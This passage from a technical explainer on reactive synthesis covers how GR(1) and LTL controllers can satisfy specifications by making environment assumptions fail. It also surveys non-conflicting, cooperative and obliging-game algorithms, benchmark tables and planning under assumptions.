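Without the move from 3 to 4, the play could never reach the assumption state or the goal. The standard algorithm would still report that the specification is realizable, because the assumption would fail in every run. The new algorithm would report that no suitable strategy exists, because W would never grow to include states 1, 2, 3 and 6.

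Majumdar and colleagues work through a larger game with ten states, two of which have no path to the goal. The new algorithm excludes both from the winning states. The standard algorithm counts both as winning and gives one of them the same rank as a state on the way to the goal, so no controller built from those ranks can reliably avoid the dead end.

### Several assumptions and guarantees

When there are several guarantees, the new algorithm handles them in turn, as the standard one does. For each guarantee, it also goes through the assumptions, treating each as the one whose condition hasn't come true while the controller waits. The controller therefore has to keep track of which guarantee it is pursuing and, while it waits, which assumption it is relying on.

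The fourth fixed point does not change the GR(1) bound on the number of symbolic steps. The known bound for a formula with *d* alternating fixed points is the number of states raised to the power *d*/2, with the exponent rounded up, so the exponent is 2 whether *d* is 3 or 4. Ehlers and colleagues reached the same conclusion for their algorithm. An implementation that handles states one at a time, however, has a worse bound than the best such method for standard GR(1), though Majumdar and colleagues conjecture that a better method could match that bound.

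### A controller that blocks while doing its job

The four nested fixed points guarantee a non-conflicting strategy only if every play that visits the goal states infinitely often also visits the assumption states infinitely often. The six-state game meets this condition because state 5 can be reached only from state 4.

The condition matters when, for example, the controlled robot's only goal is the lower middle cell. The robot can meet its guarantee by driving there and staying forever, while the other robot remains shut in the lower left corner. The new waiting condition doesn't prevent this, because the controlled robot isn't waiting for anything. Once in the cell, it is in a goal state at every step, and the goal condition requires only that it can remain among the winning states.

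A tool can test for this before synthesis by deleting all states in which a given assumption's condition is true, then checking whether any remaining play meets all the guarantees. If one does, the controller could in principle meet its guarantees without that assumption, and the tool adds the assumption's condition to the guarantees. The implication keeps its meaning, since "if A then G" is equivalent to "if A then both A and G". But the algorithm now treats "the other robot is in the upper right corner" as one of the goals and accepts a waiting state only if some path leads towards that goal, so a robot parked in the lower middle cell would have to move aside.

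The original maze also fails this test for both of its assumptions, because the other robot could stay in either of its corners forever while the controlled robot travelled between its own goals. The tool therefore has to add both assumptions to the guarantees before the theorem applies.

With these additions, the result is complete as well as sound. A non-conflicting strategy that satisfies the implication exists exactly when the starting state is in the computed set, and the ranks then give such a strategy.

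### Mazes with up to twenty goals

Majumdar and colleagues enlarged the maze by adding rows, which gave each robot one more goal per row, and by adding columns, which made the journeys longer but left only one passage in the middle. They then repeated the experiment but let the other robot move two cells per round and jump over the controlled robot. As a result, the controlled robot could no longer force the assumptions to fail.

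| Columns × rows | Goals per robot | Standard, blocking possible | New, blocking possible | Standard, blocking impossible | New, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, < 1 s | 46 states, < 1 s | 35 states, < 1 s | 50 states, < 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, < 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
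| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, < 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s | 744 states, < 1 s | 2,318 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, < 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

Wherever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a strategy that blocked the other robot. In the maze with 20 goals, that strategy had 64 states, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 and took almost ten times as long to compute.

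The standard strategy was smaller mostly because a robot that parks to block the other doesn't need a plan for visiting 20 goals. When blocking was impossible, the standard strategy for this maze grew from 64 to 3,926 states, while the new one grew only from 5,799 to 6,000. The new strategies remained larger partly because their controllers have to keep track of an assumption as well as a guarantee. The new algorithm was also still slower, taking 163 seconds compared with 37 for the standard one.

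Majumdar and colleagues also tried a shortcut that pairs each guarantee with one assumption. In the smallest maze, it found a non-conflicting strategy with 12 states instead of 46. But it took longer than the full algorithm in the maze with 20 goals and found no strategy in the wider mazes. In those mazes, the other robot can reach a given corner before the controlled robot has finished its journey, so the controller has to switch between assumptions on the way, which the shortcut doesn't allow.

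The three other benchmarks came with Slugs and contained no liveness assumptions. Both algorithms returned the same strategies in almost the same time, as expected, because Schmuck and colleagues had shown that without liveness assumptions the three-nested and four-nested formulas reduce to the same two-nested one. The evidence on how computing non-conflicting strategies affects running time therefore comes from a single family of mazes.

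### A robot that has to recharge

Majumdar and colleagues point out that their definition presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment. In the intended strategy, the controlled robot waits in the lower middle cell until the other robot reaches the upper right corner. Suppose the other robot's battery runs low on the way, and it has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go on. The controlled robot blocks its path and won't move until the other robot reaches the upper right corner, so both are stuck.

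The specification doesn't include the other robot's battery, so in the game that robot can drive to the upper right. The strategy is non-conflicting, and under the formula, the failure counts as the other robot's. The forklift that waited for a wall to disappear had the same problem, since the specification allowed a change that was impossible in the room. An engineer could add the battery to the specification, but only if they knew that the other robot needs to recharge. The algorithm would then look for a strategy that leaves the way to the charger open.

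A non-conflicting strategy may also require the environment to guess. Schmuck and colleagues describe an environment that repeatedly chooses one of two branches and must reach the end of one infinitely often. The controller decides whether a branch is open, but the environment has to choose before it sees the decision. If the controller opens the left branch on odd attempts and the right on even ones, its strategy is non-conflicting, because after any history the environment could choose the open branch next. But an environment that doesn't know the pattern might choose the closed branch every time.

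Neither problem arises if the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumptions whatever the controller does, and the real environment can carry it out. Schmuck and colleagues show that if such a strategy exists from every position the play can reach, the standard algorithm already returns non-conflicting controllers. A specification with this property is well-separated under Maoz and Ringert's test. The fourth fixed point is useful for specifications that fail the test, where the environment depends to some extent on the controller's cooperation.

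### When no strategy leaves every assumption open

Some realizable specifications have no non-conflicting strategy, just as some have no "kind" controller like those Gorenstein and colleagues synthesize. When no non-conflicting strategy exists, the new algorithm reports failure. Majumdar and colleagues suggest looking for a "minimally violating" strategy instead, but leave open how to define and compute one. They also leave open how to extend their method from GR(1) to full LTL.

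Even a non-conflicting controller may be lazy once the environment has violated one of several assumptions without being forced to. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* illustrates this with a game of pennies. In each round the controller shows heads or tails, and the environment sees this and then shows a side of its own coin or passes. The controller must match the environment infinitely often on heads and infinitely often on tails, assuming that the environment shows each side infinitely often. Because the controller can't stop the environment from showing each side infinitely often, every controller strategy is non-conflicting.

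To win, the controller must, from some point on, show heads until there is a match, then tails until there is a match, and so on. If it kept switching before a match, the environment could show both sides infinitely often and still avoid matches. But if the environment never shows heads again while the controller needs a match on heads, the controller will show heads forever without a match, although it could have had infinitely many matches on tails.

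The paper's remedy computes a library of non-conflicting strategies in advance, one for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy meets as many guarantees as possible if only the assumptions in its subset hold. While the controller runs, a monitor for each assumption estimates how likely the assumed condition is to keep coming true. At each step, the controller chooses a strategy at random, with probabilities based on the current estimates. In the game of pennies, the controller would eventually show tails almost all the time.

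The controller's behaviour provably converges to the best strategy in the library if two requirements are met. The assumptions that the environment satisfies must not depend on which non-conflicting strategy the controller uses, and for any fixed strategy, the time between successive occurrences of each satisfied condition must have a limit. In experiments with a prototype called Grace, convergence took at most a few hundred steps. The library doubles in size with each additional assumption, but the method scaled better than a direct combination of earlier techniques for robust and non-conflicting strategies.

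The robot that has to recharge doesn't meet the first of these conditions. Whether it ever reaches the upper right corner depends on where the controlled robot waits, even if the controlled robot uses only non-conflicting strategies.

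## A flight stabilizer and a delivery robot that cooperate

A non-conflicting strategy lets the environment satisfy its assumptions. An engineer may want more cooperation than that or have to accept less. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, defines fourteen levels of cooperation between a controller and its environment and gives a procedure for finding the highest level a controller can achieve. The procedure works for any LTL specification, not only GR(1).

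The first example is a system that stabilizes an aircraft by adding small forces to those the pilot selects. It must guarantee that the total force has little jitter. No stabilizer can ensure this if the pilot moves the controls wildly, so the specification assumes that the pilot's forces change in a well-behaved way. But the pilot reacts to the forces on the aircraft, including those the stabilizer adds. The stabilizer can add forces that make the pilot violate the assumption, and after that it no longer has to prevent jitter.

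Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the pilot is holding a steady course. The assumptions are that the pilot offsets whatever the stabilizer adds, and that the pilot's own force changes by at most one unit per step. The stabilizer may add anything between −1 and +1. If it adds +1, the pilot offsets this with −1. If it then switches to −1, the pilot would have to go from −1 to +1 in a single step, a change of two units, so one of the assumptions fails whatever the pilot does.

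### Why requiring "A and G" does not help

Replacing the implication with "A and G" fails for the same reason as in the maze. A pilot can jerk the stick in the first second for no reason, so no controller meets the requirement. Most assumptions cause the same problem, because engineers write them about things the controller can't bring about.

The engineer could instead keep the implication and add the assumptions to the guarantees, but this doesn't change what the implication means. In their paper on mission plans, Ehlers and colleagues demonstrate this with a counter that takes values from 0 to 3. The controller starts it at 2 and may change it by at most 1 per step. The assumption is that the counter is at 3 infinitely often, and the guarantee is that it is at 0 infinitely often. A controller that always keeps the counter at 2 satisfies this specification, even if the engineer adds "3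 infinitely often" to the guarantees.

Extra safety guarantees don't solve the problem either. If the engineer forbids the counter from staying at 2, the controller can make it alternate between 2 and 1. If the engineer also forbids the step from 1 to 2, the counter can't return to 3 after reaching 0, so the assumption fails. Forbidding the step from 2 to 1 instead would keep the counter from reaching 0.

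For this counter, "A and G" would work because the controller alone determines the value and can move it up and down between 0 and 3. When the environment also affects whether A holds, the engineer needs a requirement weaker than "A and G" but stronger than "if A then G".

### Enforcing a property or keeping it possible

Bloem and colleagues build such requirements from two conditions on a controller, where φ is any LTL property:

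- Enforce φ: every infinite run that can arise with this controller satisfies φ.
- Keep φ possible: every finite history that can arise with this controller has an infinite continuation, also with this controller, such that the whole run satisfies φ.

A controller can enforce A, G or "if A then G", and it can keep any of these or "A and G" possible. That gives seven conditions and 128 ways to combine them, but many combinations are equivalent. For example, if a controller enforces "if A then G" and keeps A possible, it also keeps "A and G" possible, because any continuation that satisfies A must also satisfy G. Merging equivalent combinations leaves fifteen. One requires nothing, so there are fourteen levels.

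Six levels include "if A then G", so every controller that reaches one of them is correct. The paper illustrates them with an IT provider whose contract covers a customer's computer:

> always (if not *working*, then eventually (*new computer* or (*working* and *supplies*)))

If the computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or the old one must work again while the provider supplies free printing materials. The specification makes three assumptions: the road to the customer is clear infinitely often; if the road is clear while a technician is working on the computer, the computer eventually works; and the road is not clear at any step when the provider deliberately blocks it.

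The table lists the six levels from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What it asks of the environment | What the IT provider could do |
|---|---|---|
| enforce A and G | nothing | no behaviour achieves this, since others may block the road forever |
| enforce G, keep A possible | nothing for G, and it can always still keep A | deliver a new computer at every step and leave the road alone |
| enforce G | nothing for G, but it may be unable to keep A | deliver a new computer at every step and block the road |
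| enforce "if A then G", keep A possible | to keep A, which it can always still do | send a technician with supplies and leave the road alone |
| enforce "if A then G", keep G possible | to help with G, though it may be unable to keep A | block the road but deliver supplies at every step, in case the computer recovers by itself |
| enforce "if A then G" | nothing in particular, and both A and G may be out of its reach | block the road and do nothing else |

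Each level implies all those below it, except that "enforce G" and "enforce 'if A then G', keep A possible" don't imply each other. The first prioritizes the guarantees and the second the assumptions, so an engineer has to decide which matters more. The customer might prefer a new computer every time, while other drivers would prefer a clear road.

The arbiter that always grants enforces G and keeps A possible, since its client can always make another request. No arbiter can do better, because the client may stop making requests. The arbiter that never grants is at the lowest of the six levels, because neither A nor G can hold after one request.

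The other eight levels, which serve the goal of never giving up, are for when no controller can enforce "if A then G".

| Level | What it asks of the environment | Next weaker levels among these eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. enforce A, keep G possible | to help with G | 2 and 3 |
| 2. enforce A | nothing for A, but G may be out of its reach | 6 |
| 3. keep "A and G" possible | to help with both in the same run | 4 |
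| 4. keep A possible, keep G possible | to help with either, though perhaps not both | 5 and 7 |
| 5. keep A possible, keep "if A then G" possible | to keep A, or to make the implication true, perhaps by breaking A | 6 and 8 |
| 6. keep A possible | to keep A, though the implication may then fail | none |
| 7. keep G possible | to help with G, though A may be out of its reach | 8 |
| 8. keep "if A then G" possible | to help with G or to break A | none |

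Levels 3 and 4 differ only for some kinds of property. If A and G both require certain things to happen infinitely often, as in the liveness part of GR(1), an environment that can always continue towards either can alternate between them and satisfy both. But if A requires an input to be true from some point on and G requires it to be false from some point on, either can still be satisfied after any finite history, yet no run satisfies both.

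Bloem and colleagues left out a weaker condition, that φ is possible at the start. A controller could meet it by having a single run that satisfies φ and behaving arbitrarily once the environment deviated from that run. Adding this condition and "A or G" would increase the number of levels to 77.

The levels are less helpful for the flight stabilizer than its place in the paper suggests. A controller keeps A possible only if A can still hold after every history, including one in which the pilot jerks the stick without provocation. If A limits how much the pilot's force may change per step, a single jerk violates it permanently, so no stabilizer keeps A possible. If the jitter limit is also a safety property, no stabilizer keeps G possible either, because small forces can't cancel a large jerk. A gentle stabilizer and one that provokes the pilot then both reach only the lowest correct level.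 The levels distinguish them only if the environment can't break the safety assumptions on its own. This difficulty doesn't arise in a GR(1) game, where the safety assumptions are rules and an unprovoked jerk is an illegal move.

### Finding the highest level and moving up

To synthesize a controller for one level, the procedure represents the controller as an infinite tree and looks for a tree that meets the level's conditions. Each node is a finite history of inputs, is labeled with the controller's next output, and has one branch for every possible next input.

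1. Translate A, G, "if A then G" and "A and G" into deterministic automata that read a run step by step and accept it if it satisfies the property.
2. For each condition of the form "enforce φ", run the automaton for φ along every branch of the tree and require it to accept them all.
3. For each condition of the form "keep φ possible", do the same but add a flag. At every node, the flag becomes true on one outgoing branch and false on the others. The automaton for φ has to accept only those infinite branches on which the flag is eventually always true.
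4. Combine the resulting tree automata into one and check whether it accepts any tree. If it does, the check also yields a controller.

The flag in step 3 works because every node has a path that stays on branches marked true forever, and that path is the continuation that satisfies φ. The automaton reads the run from its start, so it checks φ on the whole run, not just the continuation.

A level that is out of reach at the start may come within reach later, so a procedure that tries the levels in order of preference and stops at the first that succeeds can miss a better one. Suppose a controller has to trigger a start-up sequence in a neighbouring machine, and the assumption A is that the neighbour carries out the sequence correctly whenever the controller triggers it. At first the controller can't keep A possible, because the neighbour might make a mistake, which would violate A permanently.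 Once the neighbour has completed the sequence correctly, the controller can keep A possible by never triggering it again.

Bloem and colleagues therefore compute, for every level, the automaton states from which a controller can reach that level. This depends only on the current states of the automata for the four properties, not on the flags. Whenever a step leads to a state with a counterpart at a higher level, the procedure redirects the controller to that counterpart. The controller never moves down, so it changes level finitely often and then stays at the last one.

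For LTL specifications, the procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary LTL synthesis. The translation in step 1 can produce automata with doubly exponentially many states and exponentially many parts in their acceptance conditions. The check in step 4 takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of parts, so the total remains doubly exponential. The automata are still larger than in ordinary synthesis, and Bloem and colleagues expect longer running times and larger controllers in practice, though their paper contains no experiments.

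### Mission plans for robots

The same three researchers thought this procedure required too much computation for robots, so they wrote a GR(1) algorithm for the level that enforces "if A then G" and keeps A possible. They developed it for the robot that kept a moving obstacle in a corner instead of patrolling.

Ehlers and colleagues give two reasons why standard GR(1) synthesis produces uncooperative controllers. The first is the flaw in the waiting condition that Majumdar and colleagues later repaired with a fourth fixed point. The second is how the algorithm handles safety assumptions. The system has already won in any position where the environment has no legal move, so the algorithm finds these positions before most positions on the way to a goal. The controller it builds heads for the positions found earliest, whether or not they lead to the goal.

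The synthesis tool in JTLV, a verification framework, lets an engineer influence which moves a controller chooses by ranking three aims: visiting the current goal, getting closer to it, and preventing the current liveness assumption from coming true. In a small test specification with one input and two outputs, the controller could reach its goal in three steps or force the environment to violate an assumption by giving the same output twice in a row. Under all six rankings, the tool returned a controller that forced the violation, because that was the shorter way to win.

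Ehlers and colleagues changed the computation instead. They delete every move of the controller that would leave the environment without a legal move, and they add two conditions to the standard formula. In the notation used for the maze algorithm, the result is:

> νZ. μY. νX. standard(X, Y, Z) ∩ exit(X, Y) ∩ open(Z)

Here standard(X, Y, Z) is the three-part condition of the standard algorithm. A state is in exit(X, Y) if some path from it within X leads to a goal or to a state in Y, which is closer to a goal. A state is in open(Z) if, for every liveness assumption, some path from it within the winning states leads to a point where the assumption's condition comes true.

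The condition open(Z) deals with controllers that meet their own goals while blocking the environment. Majumdar and colleagues handle this case by adding assumptions to the guarantees before synthesis. In the earlier algorithm, the controller works through its own goals in turn and then through the environment's. It follows a path towards each environment goal until the environment makes a move that doesn't bring the play closer, and then goes on to the next goal. A robot may therefore still corner an obstacle for a while, but it has to let the obstacle out again.

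If no cooperative strategy exists from the starting position, an engineer can combine a standard controller with a cooperative one. The robot follows the standard strategy until the play reaches a position from which a cooperative strategy exists, and then switches to it. This is a simple form of moving up a level, although the reported experiments didn't use it.

Ehlers and colleagues implemented their algorithm in Slugs and ran it on two workspaces. One is the patrol area, with 15 by 8 cells. The other, which their abstract calls a delivery scenario, is a randomly generated maze of 32 by 32 cells with marked goal cells for the robot, a moving obstacle, and a door that is assumed to be open infinitely often. The positions of the robot and the obstacle and the state of the door give 2²¹ game positions, or about two million.

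| Workspace | Standard algorithm | Cooperative algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 8 cells | 0.8 s, 83.0 MB | 1.3 s, 83.9 MB |
| 32 × 32 maze | 27.7 s, 204.9 MB | 464.1 s, 590.3 MB |

Cooperation added half a second to synthesis time in the small workspace. In the maze, synthesis took about 17 times as long with cooperation as without it, and the innermost fixed point needed 23,276 iterations. Eight minutes is acceptable if an engineer runs synthesis once before the robot starts, but not if it must be repeated after every change to the specification. Ehlers and colleagues chose a maze because it is hard for GR(1) synthesis, and they expect better results if engineers divide the workspace into a few large regions instead of a grid.

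### Obliging games

Theorists have studied a more general version of the problem since 2010 as obliging games. Such a game has a strong goal, which the controller must enforce, and a weak goal, which it must keep possible. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, call a strategy that does both *graciously winning*. If the strong goal is "if A then G" and the weak goal is A, a graciously winning strategy is the same as a cooperative one.

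An engineer can also choose G itself as the strong goal. The controller then has to guarantee G while leaving A possible, which is the second of the six correct levels. This is harder because the controller can't rely on A being true. An IT provider who sends a technician wins the conditional game but doesn't guarantee G, since the road might stay blocked and the computer broken. To guarantee G, the provider has to deliver new computers.

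The traditional method turns an obliging game into an ordinary one by adding an automaton that keeps track of the weak goal. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* gives the size of the new game as on the order of n · q states, where *n* is the number of states in the original game and *q* is the number in the automaton. For the weak goal "each of the m assumptions holds infinitely often", *q* is about *m*. But if the weak goal consists of *k* fairness conditions, each requiring that if a certain request comes infinitely often, so does the matching grant, the automaton needs about k · 2ᵏ states, because it has to guess which requests will keep coming.

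Hausmann and Piterman avoid this automaton by having the controller propose, at each turn, an infinite run that satisfies both goals. The environment can accept the run or deviate from it at one of its own moves. After a deviation, the controller has to propose a new run from there. If the environment deviates infinitely often, the resulting run has to satisfy only the strong goal.

In the six-state game used to compare the two maze algorithms, the controller can start from state 1 and propose the run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on, which visits the assumption state 4 and the goal state 5 infinitely often. The environment can deviate only at state 2, by going back to state 1, and the controller then proposes the same run again. If the environment deviates every time, the play alternates between states 1 and 2. The assumption fails, so "if A then G" holds and the controller wins. If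 the strong goal were G, the controller would lose, because the play never reaches state 5.

The proposals also let us define what it means for the environment to win. In earlier work, the environment might have no single strategy that defeated every gracious strategy. One environment strategy produces one run against a given controller, and one run isn't enough to show that every possible continuation misses the weak goal. If the environment's strategy can depend on the whole proposed run, one of the two players always has a winning strategy.

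An algorithm can't handle infinite proposals directly, but for the usual kinds of goal it needs to consider only runs with a finite beginning and a loop, like 1, 2 and then 3, 4, 5, 6 repeated forever. There are still exponentially many of these, so Hausmann and Piterman check only whether a suitable one exists at each point, without listing them all.

With their method, the memory a controller needs grows linearly with the size of the weak goal instead of exponentially. For example, a game might have 100 states and a strong goal with 4 priorities (numbers attached to moves, where the largest that recurs forever must be even). If the weak goal has 10 fairness conditions, the bound on memory falls from 81,920 values to 2,800. With 3 fairness conditions, the old bound of 192 is lower than the new one of 1,400, because the new one includes the number of game states as a factor. Hausmann and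 Piterman conjecture that this factor is unnecessary.

For GR(1) specifications, the improvement is small. The weak goal never needed a large automaton there, and the new bound on running time is lower than the traditional method's only by a factor equal to the number of assumptions. All these figures are worst-case bounds and don't indicate how fast a program would run on a robot's specification.

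*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* reports running times for the obliging games it uses to build its library of strategies. The method solves one game for each pairing of a subset of the assumptions with a subset of the guarantees, so three assumptions and three guarantees lead to 64 games. In each game, the strong goal is to meet the chosen guarantees if the chosen assumptions hold, and the weak goal is for all the assumptions to hold.

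The paper compares this with a single strategy that is both gracious and robust, in the sense that it still meets as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. The known method for computing such a strategy takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whereas computing the library takes singly exponential time. The prototype was faster on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On a scheduler with three assumptions and three guarantees, it took 46 minutes, while the other method exceeded the one-hour limit. The largest of these games has 54 states, far fewer than the maze's two million positions.

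## Planning agents whose assumptions cannot be broken

The definitions of kind, non-conflicting and cooperative controllers add a requirement on the controller and leave the engineer's assumptions unchanged. Another approach can restrict which assumptions are allowed. Chatterjee and colleagues (2008) accept a formula as an assumption only if it is realizable for the environment, meaning that some strategy for setting the inputs satisfies the formula whatever the controller outputs.

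The smallest example from Chatterjee and colleagues has one input, *in*, and one output, *out*. The specification requires *out* to stay true until *in* comes true, which must happen at some point. No controller can meet it, since the environment may never set *in*. They call an assumption sufficient if adding it makes the specification realizable. "Eventually *in*" is sufficient, because the controller can then hold *out* true. But "eventually *out*" is also sufficient, because a controller can hold *out* false forever, which makes the assumption false. The condition that the environment must have a strategy that satisfies the assumption excludes "eventually *out*", because the environment doesn't set *out*.

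An engineer could make the same mistake with the *request*, *cancel* and *grant* signals by assuming that a grant eventually comes. The table compares this assumption with three from the paper, and all four are sufficient.

| Assumption | Realizable for the environment? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eventually *grant* | no | a controller that never grants is correct |
| never *cancel* | yes | the controller can ignore *cancel* |
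| *cancel* is low infinitely often | yes | the environment must keep lowering *cancel* even if it makes no requests |
| after each request, *cancel* is low or *grant* is high at some later step | yes | the environment has to lower *cancel* only while a request is unanswered |

The condition doesn't exclude "never *cancel*", although this assumption forbids the behaviour that the signal exists for.

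Choosing the weakest assumption that meets the condition doesn't help either. Another specification in the paper requires *out* to be true in the step after each *in*, but never in two consecutive steps. The natural assumption is that *in* never comes twice in a row. A weaker one also allows any run in which *out* at some point follows a step without *in*. The environment can still satisfy this assumption, and the specification is still realizable. But if the controller ever set *out* without a preceding *in*, the assumption would hold permanently, and the environment could then send *in* twice in a row and force the controller to violate the specification. The weaker assumption therefore restricts the controller to setting *out* only after *in*.

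Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by deriving assumptions from the environment's moves in the game. The assumptions forbid moves after which the two players could no longer satisfy the specification even by cooperating, and they require the environment to make certain other moves infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. If the specification is satisfiable, the environment can satisfy these assumptions.

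### A factory robot that does nothing

In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (2010), D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues study controllers that respond to events and decide which of their own actions to allow. Their main example is a factory where a robot arm carries products between an in tray, an oven, a drill, a press and an out tray. Each of the two product types must go through the tools in its own order, and the drill and the press must never run at the same time. Finished products of both types must reach the out tray infinitely often.

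No controller can achieve this if raw products stop arriving, so D'Ippolito and colleagues assumed that every product appears on the in tray infinitely often. To keep the model finite, they gave it a fixed number of products, each of which becomes raw again after reaching the out tray. A product can return to the in tray only if the arm has finished it. An arm that does nothing therefore makes the assumption false, and so satisfies the specification.

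For a smaller factory with one tool, the paper's synthesized controller processes both types in turn. The full model has over 2,000 states, and synthesis took three seconds and produced a controller with over 1,000 states.

D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest a better assumption:

> always (if a product reaches the out tray, then eventually it returns to the in tray)

The environment now doesn't have to act until the arm has done its part, so an idle arm can't make the assumption false. As written, the formula requires nothing before the first product is finished, so the engineer would also have to assume a first delivery of each product.

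### Anomalous controllers

D'Ippolito and colleagues call controllers like the idle arm anomalous. They use a small abstract example to separate the two properties mentioned earlier, best effort and assumption preservation. The assumption is that an event *a* occurs infinitely often, and the controller must perform each of two goal actions infinitely often. It can start in one of two ways that matter here:

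- On the good branch, *a* keeps occurring, and after each *a* the controller can perform a goal action.
- On the bad branch, the controller can't meet its goals any more if *a* keeps occurring. The event *a* is still possible, but only if the controller takes further steps that allow it.

| Controller | Best effort? | Assumption preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| takes the good branch and alternates between its goals | yes | yes |
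| takes the bad branch and then blocks *a* | no | no |
| may take either branch, and blocks *a* on the bad one | yes | no |

A best-effort controller blocks the assumption only after histories where every correct controller would have to block it. The controller that always takes the bad branch fails this condition at the start, because another correct controller takes the good branch from there.

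The controller that may take either branch passes this test, even though it can end up blocking *a* just as the other controller does. It passes because it leaves the assumption possible at the start, and once it is on the bad branch, every correct controller has to block *a*, since the goals are out of reach. The definition of best effort therefore allows the block and doesn't take into account the decision that made it necessary. Assumption preservation doesn't allow the block, because the environment could still have produced *a* infinitely often if the controller had let it.

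### Assumption compatibility

An engineer can check the assumptions once instead of checking each controller. The assumptions are compatible with the environment if, from every state of its model, the environment has a strategy that satisfies them whatever the controller does. To test this, a tool can run ordinary synthesis from each state with the controller's liveness goal replaced by "false", so that the controller can win only by making the assumptions fail. One of the two players always has a winning strategy in these games, so if the controller has none, the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumptions.

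Maoz and Ringert's test for well-separation uses the same impossible goal but drops the controller's safety guarantees, which D'Ippolito and colleagues keep. The test by D'Ippolito and colleagues does not increase the complexity of synthesis, and *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the guide to their tool MTSA, gives a one-line command for it.

Compatibility is enough to rule out anomalous controllers. If a correct controller made the assumptions impossible to satisfy after some history, its remaining moves would be a winning strategy for the goal "false" from the state it had reached, because the assumptions would fail in every continuation. Compatibility means that no state has such a strategy, so every correct controller is assumption preserving and therefore also best effort.

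*Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2013) presents compatibility as a methodological guideline, and the algorithm from 2010 works without it. Bloem and colleagues call the condition "rather strong". It fails whenever the environment needs some cooperation from the controller to meet its assumptions, even if a good controller would cooperate. The arbiter with one client and the maze of Majumdar and colleagues both fail it.

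An engineer who insists on compatibility has to rewrite these assumptions. For the arbiter this is easy. The recurrence assumption, "always eventually *r*", becomes:

> always eventually (*r* or *pending*)

Here *pending* is true while a request is waiting for a grant. A client that makes one request and waits forever now satisfies both assumptions, so an arbiter that never grants the request does not meet its specification.

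The maze is harder because the engineer could exempt the other robot from visiting its corners while the controlled robot is in the way, but would have to define "in the way" exactly. If the exception covered too many positions, the other robot could stay in a middle cell without violating its assumption, and no controller could reach both goals.

### An assumption as a set of strategies

In planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, the controller is an agent and the assumptions describe how its world works. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. An agent achieves its goal under the assumption if the goal holds in its run against every strategy in the set. If the engineer writes the assumption as an LTL formula A, the set contains every environment strategy that satisfies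 A whatever the agent does.

With the rewritten arbiter assumptions, the set includes the strategy of a client that makes a request whenever none is pending. An arbiter that never grants receives one request from this client, leaves it unanswered and fails its specification. It can't meet the specification by making A false, because this client and every other client in the set satisfy A whatever the arbiter does. The comparison therefore includes no run in which A is false.

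With the original assumptions, no client can satisfy A against an arbiter that never grants, so the set is empty. Every agent would then achieve every goal, because a goal has to hold only against members of the set. Aminof and colleagues therefore require consistency, meaning that the set must contain at least one strategy. For a formula, this is the condition Chatterjee and colleagues set in 2008. In a two-page summary, *Synthesis under Assumptions* (2018), Aminof and colleagues write that under their definition, the problem of agents falsifying assumptions is "completely avoided".

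Consistency affects how an engineer describes even the basic rules of a planning domain, which define when each action is available and what it can lead to. For example, a rule might be that a robot that moves from Room 1 can only be in Room 1 or Room 4 at the next step. A formula requiring every step of the run to follow the rules would not be an assumption, because the environment can't stop the agent from attempting an unavailable action. Aminof and colleagues require the environment to follow the rules only until the agent first attempts such an action. After that, the environment may do anything, so the agent has a reason not to attempt one.

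Planners also often assume fairness, meaning that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. The environment can always satisfy this assumption by cycling through the outcomes. If the Lego forklift's specification had used such an assumption about leaving a station, the forklift could not have made it false by stopping, because the assumption requires something of the environment only if the forklift keeps trying to leave.

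### Solving the implication after all

Under this definition, the implication "if A then G" does not correctly describe the problem, but Aminof and colleagues prove that it is enough for finding a solution. If A is consistent, some agent strategy achieves G under assumption A exactly when some agent strategy satisfies the implication against every environment.

A strategy that satisfies the implication against every environment also satisfies it against those that keep A, and there G must hold. Conversely, suppose that no agent strategy satisfies the implication. One of the players must have a winning strategy, so the environment has one that ensures "A and not G" whatever the agent does. This strategy keeps A, so it belongs to the set, and no agent achieves G against it.

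However, the two problems have different solutions. An agent that has to satisfy the implication must also deal with environments that satisfy A against its own strategy but would violate it against another. Aminof and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because the environment has no access to the agent's chosen strategy.

Ordinary synthesis tools can therefore handle planning under assumptions. For LTL, planning under assumptions and checking that a formula is a consistent assumption are both complete for doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME), as is ordinary synthesis. If the formulas are fixed and only the planning domain grows, singly exponential time is enough.

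### A fault that the agent need not expect

The proof that the two kinds of solution differ uses an example with two signals. This example has the same form as the specification from the student team that assumed an engine fault is gone whenever the robot is at its point of origin. Suppose the robot also has the goal of being at the origin whenever there is a fault. In a single step, the environment first reports whether there is a fault, and the agent then chooses the robot's position.

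| Environment | Agent | A: if fault, then away from origin | G: if fault, then at origin | "if A then G" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | either position | true | true | true |
| fault | stays away | true | false | false |
| fault | goes to the origin | false | true | true |

The assumption is consistent, because the environment can keep it by never reporting a fault. No other strategy keeps it whatever the agent does. The set therefore contains no strategy that reports a fault, so every agent achieves the goal under the assumption, even one that would stay away from the origin if a fault occurred.

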